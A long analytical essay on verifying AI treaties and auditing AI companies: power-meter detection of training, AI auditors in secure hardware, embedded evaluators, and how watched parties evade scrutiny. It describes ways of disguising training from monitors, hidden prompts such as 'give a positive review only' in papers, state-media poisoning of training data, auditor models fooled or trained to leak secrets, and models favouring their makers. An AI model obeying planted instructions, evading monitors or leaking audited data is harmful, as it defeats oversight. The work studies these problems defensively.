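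Watching for longer would not necessarily catch the 13% of runs that went undetected on the first day. For nearly all of them, the evidence did not build up over time, so the same test would keep missing them. Whether an 87% chance of detection would deter a government depends on what it stands to gain from violating the treaty and on the penalty if it is caught.

All these detection rates come from simulated power readings. The simulation of training is based on published measurements of chips and data centres. Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulation of inference themselves and haven't compared it with real readings. Some real inference is probably more regular than what they simulated. For example, a company that processes millions of documents overnight may repeat the same steps for hours, so its site could set off false alarms.

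The figures for extra compute come from real training runs, but the model had only 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), which is tiny by current standards. Hiding a frontier run could take more or less extra compute than these figures suggest. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that equipment for smoothing a site's power use could hide the rhythm, even if the operator installed it to help the electricity grid. Inspectors would then have to put a meter closer to the chips.

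The method also doesn't show how much computation a training run has used, and the draft treaty allows runs below its limit. A power meter might reveal that a site was training a model, but inspectors would need something else to tell a legal run of 10²³ operations from an illegal one of 10²⁵.

### Measuring how much computation took place

Every computing operation uses electricity, so a site's total consumption puts some limit on how much secret work it can do. A companion study, Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), found that this limit is loose. The energy an operation needs varies a great deal, and the site's operator controls many of the causes. An honest site doing its declared work inefficiently can use as much electricity as a dishonest one doing the same work efficiently plus some secret work.

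The researchers showed that an operator using Nvidia's A100 chips could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity, and they could not rule out as much as 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster.

Inspectors can set a much tighter limit on hidden work if they can rerun the declared work and measure how much energy it should have used. Under the strictest conditions, the share of computing capacity that could be hidden fell to 5.9%. Even that could be too much at a large site. If the result held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could hide as much work as 5,900 of them could do at full speed, enough to pass 10²⁴ operations in a day or two. If the treaty's threshold were 10²⁷ operations, inspectors would have years to notice the hidden work before it passed the threshold.

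A sensor on each chip can show more about what type of work the chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 AI models or did other work. A machine-learning classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

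Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. After learning from examples of the other disguises, the classifier caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time once the researchers added a rule designed for it. These measurements are real, unlike the simulated readings for whole sites, but they come from a single chip. Inspectors would also need physical access to fit the probes and make sure nobody tampered with them.

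The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers increasingly improve a model's results by using more computation when it answers questions. A treaty that limited only training would not limit that improvement, even if inspectors could detect training accurately.

### Where AI helps, and what nuclear inspectors already do

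Most of these checks, such as timing a ping, counting chips, reading a meter and interviewing staff, need instruments and inspectors rather than AI. Even Kimpson and colleagues' detector relies on conventional signal processing, with no training on examples.

AI is more useful where the data are too complicated for a simple rule or too plentiful for people to review. Examples include Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier and software that searches satellite images. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that if a treaty restricted training on text written by AI, inspectors could use AI-text detectors to check a developer's training data. Governments might also agree on an AI auditor to test each other's secret models without revealing them.

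Nuclear monitoring offers a precedent for this division of labour. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has more than 300 monitoring stations worldwide, many of which detect vibrations in the ground. Its software has to group the signals that come from the same earthquake or explosion. In 2013 the computer scientists Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth reported that NET-VISA, a program using statistical models learned from past events, missed about 60% fewer events than the software then in use. It also found some that human analysts had missed.

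The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. It has been working on machine learning to help inspectors review its camera footage. But Baker and colleagues would copy simpler IAEA practices for AI, including cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them and visits during construction to make sure that a building has no hidden rooms. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so even a mature inspection system depends on outside help to find hidden sites.

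Detecting AI training runs differs from detecting nuclear tests in several ways. Stations in other countries can pick up the vibrations from an underground explosion, but a training run leaves no comparable signal far from the site. Seismologists can also train their software on decades of recorded earthquakes and nuclear tests. Nobody has similar records of governments hiding training runs, so researchers have to invent methods of concealment themselves and may not think of the best ones.

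The compute needed for a given AI ability can fall quickly, unlike the amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. Inspectors also can't track a finished model as they track uranium, because anyone with access to its files can copy them.

### The trials that would settle feasibility

Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat their study with real training on many chips and a meter outside them, but they don't yet have the equipment. That trial would show whether power meters can be used to police a known site. The operators should switch between training and inference on days the analysts don't know about, and should include the regular kinds of inference most likely to cause false alarms. A separate team should try to hide the training by any means it can think of.

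To show with 95% confidence that an innocent site sets off an alarm on fewer than one day in 1,000, the trial would need about 3,000 days of monitoring innocent sites without an alarm. With ten sites monitored at once, that would take ten months. Measuring the detection rate would be quicker, since a few hundred training runs would be enough.

Testing whether inspectors can find hidden chips needs a harder version of the blind search for unannounced data centres, one where the owners actively hide them. A government could set up several secret clusters of different sizes on its own territory and invite inspectors to look for them using satellites, electricity records, sales data and interviews. If the inspectors reliably found clusters of 10,000 H100s but missed those of 1,000, a treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ operations might be verifiable, because a single cluster of 1,000 would take 32 years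 to reach it. The same cluster would reach a limit of 10²⁴ in 12 days, so inspectors could miss a violation.

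## AI auditors with access to confidential records

A power meter may show that a data centre is training a model, but the records of which model it is and how the company tested it are on the company's own computers. Companies have some good reasons to keep these records secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. But outsiders can't check much without the records. Ammann and Dalrymple point out in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that a full evaluation may require a developer to hand over its most valuable property, the model, while an evaluation without that access may not be effective or trustworthy.

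Anthropic and a committee of the British Parliament are arguing over access to the full version of METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company removed most of the key evidence from the assessment. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full version, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the company's letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply under the same title, Byrne (2026) argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the report, but not a reason to refuse to show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Even if the committee promised secrecy, Anthropic would have to trust everyone who handled the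 copy.

### Structured transparency

Structured transparency means arrangements that let a party learn an agreed fact from secret data without seeing the rest. If they worked well, they would answer a common objection to the inspection view, that inspectors may leak what they see. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask and colleagues, 2020) sets out the framework. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies it to AI.

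Bluemke and colleagues begin with the problems of sharing documents directly. The recipient can copy the document, and the sender may have edited it. It also usually contains more than the recipient needs, as when a customer proves her age in a bar with a driving licence that also shows her address. The two sides can ask a trusted third party to inspect the document instead, but that party then knows more than either side, and somebody has to oversee it.

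Suppose a company's system card states that on 3 March, before releasing a model, the company asked it 400 questions about biological weapons and it refused to answer 97% of them. A regulator wants to know whether this test took place. The company doesn't want to hand over the questions, which could themselves be dangerous. The framework breaks the problem into five parts.

| Part | What it requires in this example | One way to provide it |
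|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Software checks the test logs, but no outsider can read them | Encryption or secure hardware |
| Output privacy | The regulator can't work out the questions from the answer | Limits on how many answers it gets and how detailed they are |
| Input verification | The logs are genuine and come from the model the company released | Digital signatures and dates |
| Output verification | The agreed check, unaltered, produced the answer | Proof of exactly which program ran |
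| Flow governance | Neither side can change the check alone | Digital keys held by several parties |

Output privacy is hard to protect because a regulator who could keep asking questions might deduce figures the company never agreed to disclose. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one possibility in about a million. *Security without Dystopia*, an essay on monitoring and privacy, suggests a "query budget" that fixes the number of questions the regulator can ask. It notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted surveillance flights over their military sites under similar limits on how often the aircraft could come and what sensors they could carry.

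A private audit would be useless to the regulator unless it also verified that the records were genuine. Otherwise, the company could write 400 fake log entries the night before, and the audit would confirm that they matched the system card.

### Forethought's two designs

In one of Forethought's designs, an AI compares an institution's internal records with its public claims. The institution regularly deposits its operational data in a secure repository run by or for an oversight body, and people have no routine access to it. Other software indexes everything the institution says in public, such as press releases, regulatory filings and budgets. The AI looks for mismatches between the records and the public statements, and for decisions that broke the institution's normal procedures. It investigates each one and alerts a person only if the problem seems serious and the evidence strong. The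 alert describes the finding without releasing the underlying data.

Forethought's example is the UK Post Office. For years it prosecuted people who ran its branches over shortfalls shown by its Horizon computer system, and hundreds of those prosecutions were wrongful. The Post Office maintained that Horizon was reliable, while Fujitsu, which supplied the system, kept a log of its known errors. An AI with access to both the Post Office's claims and the log could have flagged the contradiction long before the courts recognised it. But the log belonged to a contractor, so a repository of only the Post Office's records might not have included it.

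Evaluators have already compared an AI company's public claims with its confidential records by hand. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in the internal version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read the internal version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An AI could find a gap like this in seconds. The public statement was defensible, because 1.97 is less than 2, but someone has to decide whether it was also misleading.

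Forethought's other design is an AI auditor that two organisations hire together. They agree on the questions, and the auditor reviews all the data of the organisation under audit and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports to both sides its conclusions, how satisfied it was with its access, and whether anyone seemed to be trying to distort the result. Afterwards the operator deletes the data from the auditor's servers.

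In the biological weapons test example, the auditor could compare the logs with other records from the same day. If the logs showed 400 answers but no chips had been running the model on 3 March, the auditor would ask the company why. A forger would have to make all the records consistent, which is harder than inventing a log.

An advantage of AI auditors over human ones is that their memory of confidential records can be deleted. At the strictest of the six confidentiality levels described in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Such rules limit who knows a secret, but those people still know it after the job ends.

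One possible early use that Forethought lists is checking that the documents one side withholds from a lawsuit are legally privileged. Forethought considers the full design technically difficult because the most useful versions would need to be very reliable.

### A model in a sealed box

Cryptographers have worked on a version of this problem since 1982, when Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out who was richer without revealing their wealth. The resulting methods, called secure multi-party computation, can in principle answer any question about two parties' secrets and reveal nothing else. In practice, large calculations are far too slow. The parties also have to express their question as an exact calculation, which is easy for comparing two fortunes but hard for judging whether a company tested its model properly.

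In 2025 Ilia Shumailov and co-authors proposed using a capable AI model as a trusted third party where cryptography is impractical. The model would read both sides' secrets, pass on only what they had agreed to share, and keep no memory of the rest. The two sides would have to rely on the model and the machine it runs on rather than on a mathematical guarantee.

*Auditor in a box*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a working prototype of this idea. The two parties first write and sign a plan that lists the data each will supply, every instruction to the model, every piece of ordinary code, and what the system may output. The model then runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The hardware produces a measurement of the code it is running, and any change to the code changes the measurement. Each party encrypts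 its data so that only that environment can read it. Finally, ordinary code filters the output and can reduce it to a single yes or no.

In the developers' main worked example, an AI company does the monitoring. Some business customers insist that the company keep none of their conversations, so it can't notice a dangerous request spread across several innocent-looking messages. In the prototype, the company would store the conversations in encrypted form and could search them only through the box. The box would first check that the search fell within a published policy, so a company allowed to look for biological weapons couldn't look for political opinions. The same system could also regularly check the company's own conduct, such as whether it had used certain personal data in training.

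The prototype runs its example plans from start to finish on real secure hardware, but its developers say the public demonstration is ready only for light testing. Bluemke and colleagues describe an older project in which Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand planned in 2023 to let outside researchers study the companies' recommendation algorithms through privacy-protecting software. In that project, the software controlled access, but people rather than AI would do the auditing.

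### Missing records, mistakes and leaks

An auditor can only judge the records it gets. A commenter on *Auditor in a box* objects that letting each party submit its own data makes tampering too easy, and would prefer to connect the box directly to the data centre. A direct connection still wouldn't show what the company does on other systems. The developers propose that a human evaluator with broad access work out which questions to ask, set up the automated checks, and return periodically to make sure the company hasn't disconnected them or moved the work elsewhere.

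Even honest companies can have incomplete records, as Anthropic did when its search for security incidents missed a set of transcripts. An auditor with all the records may still not know how to interpret them. For example, if only the engineers know how the company labels its computing jobs, the auditor might not be able to tell from a schedule which ones were training runs.

Signing records when they are made would help prevent forgery. If the company had to deposit a digital fingerprint of each test log on the day of the test, it couldn't invent a test in June and date it to March, though the tests it did run could still be bad ones.

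The auditor will also make mistakes. Forethought thinks that current systems can do the basic comparison fairly reliably but may not be able to avoid false alarms across very large amounts of data. It suggests a right of rebuttal, which the prototype's developers have developed into a more detailed appeals process inside the box. They argue that if an accusation is false, some exonerating evidence must exist, and the accused has every reason to produce it. A public ledger would record every failed appeal, so that a guilty party couldn't keep rewording its defence until one version worked. The developers think this would resolve "basically any dispute", and that they can therefore make the auditor quick to raise alarms.

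Innocent people may be unable to prove their innocence. In the Post Office Horizon scandal, the evidence that could have cleared innocent branch managers was in a computer system that other people controlled. A company under audit is in a stronger position because it holds its own records, but it may have deleted the relevant ones in a routine clear-out and so be unable to meet the burden of proof.

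The output filter sets an unusually clear limit on leaks. A box that releases one bit (a single yes or no) each week can reveal at most 52 bits a year through its answers, about enough to spell a six-letter word. An attacker might get more by exploiting the flaws that researchers keep finding in such hardware. This risk may be acceptable for two firms that already trust the same cloud provider, but the developers acknowledge that an agreement between the United States and China would need much more careful thought.

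Such a narrow answer can also omit important information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's best estimate in November was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. If Byrne's committee asked a sealed auditor whether that evidence supported the estimate, an answer of "yes" would leave out most of what the committee needed to know.

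Both sides also have to trust the model's maker. The prototype uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so that both parties can examine it. But the company under audit can then test its own copy until it finds text that fools the model, and put that text in its records. A closed model is harder to test this way, but its builder could have trained it to pass on secret information. For example, the commenter suggests, the model might make a false accusation only if the company is using a particular secret technique. The company would win its appeal, but the builder would have learned that it uses the technique. The commenter proposes using five models from five firms in different countries and releasing only what a majority agree on, so that at least three firms would have to collude. It may be difficult to find five good enough models that the audited companies did not build.

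### The people already inside

AI companies have begun to admit human evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give an outside team ongoing access like an employee's, and compared the team to the supervisors who work inside banks. By mid-October, six METR staff had company equipment and a place to work at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR assessed Anthropic's research speed over about eleven weeks, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. It held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use.

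In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope. The rules on what evaluators may publish have changed quickly.

| Arrangement | Publication | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic could veto it | Any part |
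| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto | Any non-public information |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Independent, though OpenAI can request delays | Confidential information |

In October, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would lose its veto and be unable to silence its evaluators. The company's right to redact has turned out to matter more than the veto. Jurkovic and colleagues' October review was subject to the veto but lost nothing, whereas redaction removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment.

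METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, but they can't judge whether each removal was necessary. METR (2025) checked the redactions in an earlier pilot report by Anthropic and found them justified on balance. Nobody independent has publicly done the same for METR's own report. An AI auditor might be well suited to this job, since the document is short and the question is narrow. Forethought proposes a similar tool for government, which would help inspectors general check whether agencies had good grounds for withholding documents.

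Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and it says some of its people have strong social ties to them. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it received free use of the company's models, and it says several other developers have given it similar help. These ties are a reason for caution, though METR's published doubts about Anthropic's monitoring suggest that it is still willing to criticise the company.

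Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't end its supervisors' access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that, in the same month as Amodei's promise, the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. An AI auditor would have the same weakness, because secure hardware can prove that an agreed check ran but can't make a company agree to it.

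Six American companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates some pressure to agree. Anthropic describes this as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". METR's team would fit that description, but so might an accounting firm that reads the company's policies once a year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due only on 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), so some auditors may start work before they know what to measure the companies against. Hiring an auditor also doesn't settle what the auditor may publish, and the experience of November suggests that this will determine how much the public learns.

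### A pilot with an answer key

The dispute between Anthropic and Byrne's committee would make a good first trial because METR's staff have already seen the evidence. The committee could write ten questions about the removed passages, and Anthropic could approve them if each answer were limited to "supports the finding", "does not support it" or "unclear". METR would seal its own answers. An AI auditor would then read the full report inside secure hardware and answer the same questions. Ten answers with three options each reveal at most 16 bits of information, so Anthropic would risk very little. If the auditor mostly agreed with METR, including on which points were unclear, the committee would have some reason to trust it with questions that no human evaluator had answered.

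That trial would not test whether an auditor can cope with a dishonest company, since METR and the auditor would see the same document. To test that, a developer could let an outside team tamper with a copy of its records. The team might start with the records of 120 real safety tests, leave 60 unchanged, and delete or fake the rest, using AI to keep the fakes consistent as a cheating company would. Human evaluators and an AI auditor would then judge separately which tests had taken place as described. If the auditor caught all 60 changes, its true miss rate would probably be below 5%. Its verdicts on the 60 untouched tests would show how often it wrongly flags genuine records.

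The organisers should run the trial twice, once with fingerprints deposited on the day of each test and once without. If the auditor could detect the fakes only with the fingerprints, regulators should require companies to start depositing them now, because nobody can add a reliable date to a record afterwards.

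## How watched parties respond

A company that knows how an AI auditor works can prepare its records with the auditor in mind. Similarly, companies and governments that know what a monitoring tool looks for can disclose less, hide the activity or fill the web with misleading material. They can also put pressure on the watchers, some of whom use tools sold by the companies they monitor.

### Writing for machine readers

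Investors were reading public documents by machine long before AI watchdogs existed. American companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investment funds use software to download the reports in bulk and trade on their contents. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examined whether companies had changed their writing in response. Automated downloads of these reports grew from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016.

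The researchers studied filings from those years. They counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day, and used past downloads to estimate how many machine readers each company could expect. Companies that could expect more machine readers wrote filings that software could process more easily, for example by making tables simple to separate from the text. The number of other readers made no meaningful difference.

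Clearer tables help everyone, but companies also changed their wording. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial documents, and trading software adopted it. After 2011, companies with many machine readers cut back on those words more than other companies did. They did not cut back on words from the Harvard list, an older list of negative words in general English that investors already had. The publication date was unrelated to any company's fortunes, so this is good evidence that companies were writing for the software.

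According to Cao and colleagues, use of "correction" fell by 38% after 2011, "restatement" by a third and "declined" by a fifth. The companies with the most machine readers changed the most. Companies probably had less bad news to report as the economy recovered from the financial crisis, but the recovery doesn't easily explain that difference. Managers seem to have adapted their voices too. In 43,462 recordings of earnings calls, managers who expected more machine listeners sounded more positive, even after the researchers allowed for how good the earnings were.

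Cao and colleagues conclude that any monitoring program learns from documents whose authors didn't know about it, so its training data contain no examples of how authors will respond to it. A tool that reads past safety frameworks accurately may do worse on those that companies write after they learn how it works.

A company can also leave out bad news. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* offers a theory of why companies might do this more when investors use AI to read disclosures. Because AI sometimes invents facts, investors trust its account of a disclosure a little less, so disclosing benefits the company less. The invented facts also make it harder to notice when a company has stayed silent. The study tested the theory using the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and found that companies whose investors relied more on AI reduced their voluntary disclosures.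 Forethought foresaw a similar incentive from its own OSINT tool. AI developers have plenty of room to withhold bad news, because the law requires little of what they publish.

Some companies publish bad news where AI readers are likely to miss it or play it down, according to Bloomberg Law's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). Putting the news in a long filing may be enough. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) took real disclosures from 20 company filings and asked AI models for an investment judgment with and without each one. Removing clearly bad news led the most capable open-weight model to judge companies more favourably when it saw only a short excerpt, but made no difference when it saw the whole filing.

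The effect in the short excerpts was small, and the researchers call this part of their work exploratory. The effect still matters for long documents such as Anthropic's August risk report. The model could read the bad news, but the news did not affect its overall verdict. A watchdog would probably get better results by having the model judge each passage separately before it judges the whole document.

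### Hiding from satellites

In late 1995 American intelligence agencies detected preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, India. The United States protested, and many observers credit the protest with persuading India to hold off. India carried out several tests at the same site on 11 and 13 May 1998. An American official told reporters that "we had zero warning", according to *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998).

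According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, satellite images could have given early warning, but nobody analysed them in time. The Archive also says that India had learned from being caught in 1995 and concealed its preparations far better. Diamond (1998) reported in *India able to evade satellites* that recent pictures had shown nothing unusual, so none of the analysts responsible for India were on alert on the Sunday night when the first clear signs appeared.

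AI would help a great deal with the first failure, because software can examine every image as it arrives, even on a Sunday night. AI would help much less with concealment, because the earlier pictures contained little for it to find. A run of reassuring results might even have made the analysts less watchful.

When a watchdog uses its evidence, it can show the watched party which methods of concealment have failed. American officials faced this problem in 1995, when they could stop India's planned nuclear test only by using their evidence of it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* cites a New York Times story, published after India's 1998 tests, headlined "U.S. May Have Helped India Hide Its Nuclear Activity". Epoch AI takes a similar risk when it explains how it recognises data centres by their cooling equipment. An intelligence agency can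 sometimes keep its methods secret, but a public watchdog usually can't, because readers have little reason to trust a finding they can't check.

After India's nuclear tests, a Senate aide asked what the failure to detect the preparations implied about verifying a test ban. It may have implied less than the aide feared, because the treaty bans explosions rather than preparations, and its monitoring stations are built to detect explosions. But India needed secrecy only until the tests were over, and then announced them itself. The developer of a forbidden AI model might likewise need to hide a training run only until it finished. Inspectors who discovered the run a month later could punish the developer but might not be able to recover every copy of the model.

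### Polluting what the tools read

An AI tool that searches the web also reads what governments publish there. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles from datasets used to train language models. State media include both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose editorial line the government controls. The controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

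The study's other figures suggest that this rise came mostly from a loss of independent outlets' pages rather than a flood of propaganda. State media of all kinds made up 0.36% of the pages in the English dataset in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Controlled outlets therefore grew only from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The researchers attribute the recent fall to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. Independent broadcasters were trying to protect their work from AI companies, but this left government-controlled outlets with most of the remaining state media pages. The size of the rise also depends on how outlets are labeled. The study classed them by their status in 2025, when it counted the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Voice of America, as controlled. With labels from 2022, controlled outlets' share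 of state media pages rises from 33% to 82%.

The sources an AI tool reads affect what it reports. When models were given a country's state media to consult on a territorial dispute, their answers moved toward that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English-language material, which governments mostly aim at foreigners.

Training data can have a similar effect even when the model runs no search. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is a correlation, but when they further trained an open-weight model on Chinese state-coordinated media, it became more favourable toward the Chinese government. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, found that AI systems also cite a country's state-controlled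 outlets more when users ask in that country's language. Someone using AI to investigate a government should therefore ask in at least two languages and compare the sources cited.

Some websites seem to exist mainly for AI to read. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin sites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, thinks the network is almost certainly an attempt to shape chatbots' answers. Its paper *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, held 37 pages from the network's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

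A page in the archive won't necessarily influence a model. DFRLab gave one of Meta's older models the opening of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT, and the model completed it almost word for word. But the model couldn't reproduce anything from another Russian operation, which had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Many pages from a Chinese operation were saved without their content because the archive's software couldn't handle how the sites were built. DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda pages themselves, since most of them were newer than the model.

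Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false claims vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that they did so in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids* tested four chatbots the following month and found a rate of 5% across 416 answers. It criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, publishing too little of its method, and counting some answers that had identified the claims as disinformation. The newer study was also small, with only 13 questions, so 5% isn't a reliable general rate either.

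The chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only in answer to narrow questions that reputable outlets had barely covered, gaps the researchers call "data voids". Watchdogs ask such questions all the time, though most people rarely do. For example, if only three people have written about a data centre's permits and two of them work for its owner, an AI tool may just summarise the owner's account. The tool should report how many independent sources it found, and count several sites repeating one press release as a single source.

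Scientists have tried to influence AI readers more directly. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 papers posted online with hidden text that software could read. The text included instructions such as "give a positive review only", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The authors expected some reviewers to leave the work to AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) found an 18th paper and rejects the defence that the instructions were traps for lazy reviewers, because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests.

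In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded only the abstracts of papers, without hidden text or changes to the science, and clearly raised the AI reviewers' scores for more than a third of the papers. Hidden text exposes its author when someone finds it, but such rewording is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing. A company that polished its safety report in the same way would break no rule.

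*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable to hidden instructions in papers, while others are much more resistant. It also describes an experiment where AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to AI-written papers that reported no real experiments. A watchdog can reduce the risk from clever wording by asking for facts it can check, such as a test's date and number of questions, instead of asking how convincing a report is, but this won't help if the company invented the test.

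### Restricting images and pressing watchdogs

Governments can also limit the evidence watchers can buy. The United States licenses its commercial satellite companies and can order them, for reasons of national security or foreign policy, to stop photographing an area. It has sometimes used its position as a customer instead. In 2001 it bought exclusive rights to one company's detailed images of Afghanistan, and in March 2025 it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been providing.

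A US law passed in 1996 bars American companies from selling satellite images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from foreign companies. The limit was 2 metres per pixel for many years and has been 40 centimetres since 2020. Epoch AI needs 30 centimetres or better to count the fans on a cooling unit, which helps it estimate a data centre's power. A government protected by such a limit doesn't have to hide its data centres, because outsiders can find the buildings but can't estimate their power this way. Governments often have good reasons for restrictions, such as protecting troops, and watchdogs can sometimes buy images from another country. But a watchdog that depends on one country's satellites will be weakest when it investigates that country or its allies.

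Companies can directly pressure those who monitor them. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's SB 53. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's litigation with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from changing its corporate structure.

OpenAI suspected that Musk was backing some of its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the filing raised reasonable questions about who was funding the group. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, replied that Musk was not, and objected that OpenAI had demanded Encode's private communications about SB 53. The funding question was relevant to the lawsuit, but it is less clear why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill to answer it.

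Whatever OpenAI intended, a subpoena that takes a large company little effort to issue can occupy a small nonprofit for weeks. It also worries people who have spoken to the nonprofit in confidence. The Midas Project still made both of its public accusations about OpenAI's safety rules the year after the subpoenas, but nobody knows how many smaller groups decided not to write about the company.

Watched parties may influence watchdogs more effectively with money and friendship than with threats. In *How Watchdogs are Silenced*, Poulson (2023) argues that board seats, donations and personal ties lead civil liberties groups to go easy on companies they would otherwise criticise. He also cites C4ADS, a nonprofit known for investigating evasion of US sanctions. It received about 89% of its 2021 revenue from the US government. Poulson is a campaigner, and his cases don't show what these groups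 would have done without the money. But a group with that much government funding would find it hard to investigate the government, even if nobody asked it to hold back.

### Whose model does the reading

Many monitoring tools run on models made by the companies they are supposed to watch. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's AI agent, for example, ran on a model from Anthropic, one of the companies the index scores. Such a company controls the watchdog's access to the model and the price it pays, and may learn what the watchdog is investigating. The model's output might also be biased towards its maker.

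Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested for such favouritism and registered their main method in advance, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most striking result. They gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 models made by those companies. They prompted each model in 25 ways, for example by asking whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more. Other AI models scored how favourable the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5.

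The researchers measured a model's partiality as the extra favour it showed its own maker, after adjusting for the model's usual tone and for how favourably models in general treated each story. Without these adjustments, a model might seem partial only because its answers are generally positive or because the stories about its maker are mild. On their scale, zero means no favouritism, and 1 would mean that a model always gave its own company the most favourable answer possible and other companies the least favourable.

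| Company | Partiality of its models | Evidence of favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | Strong |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | Strong |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | Strong |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | Strong |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | None |
| Meta | −0.003 | None |
| Google | −0.011 | None |

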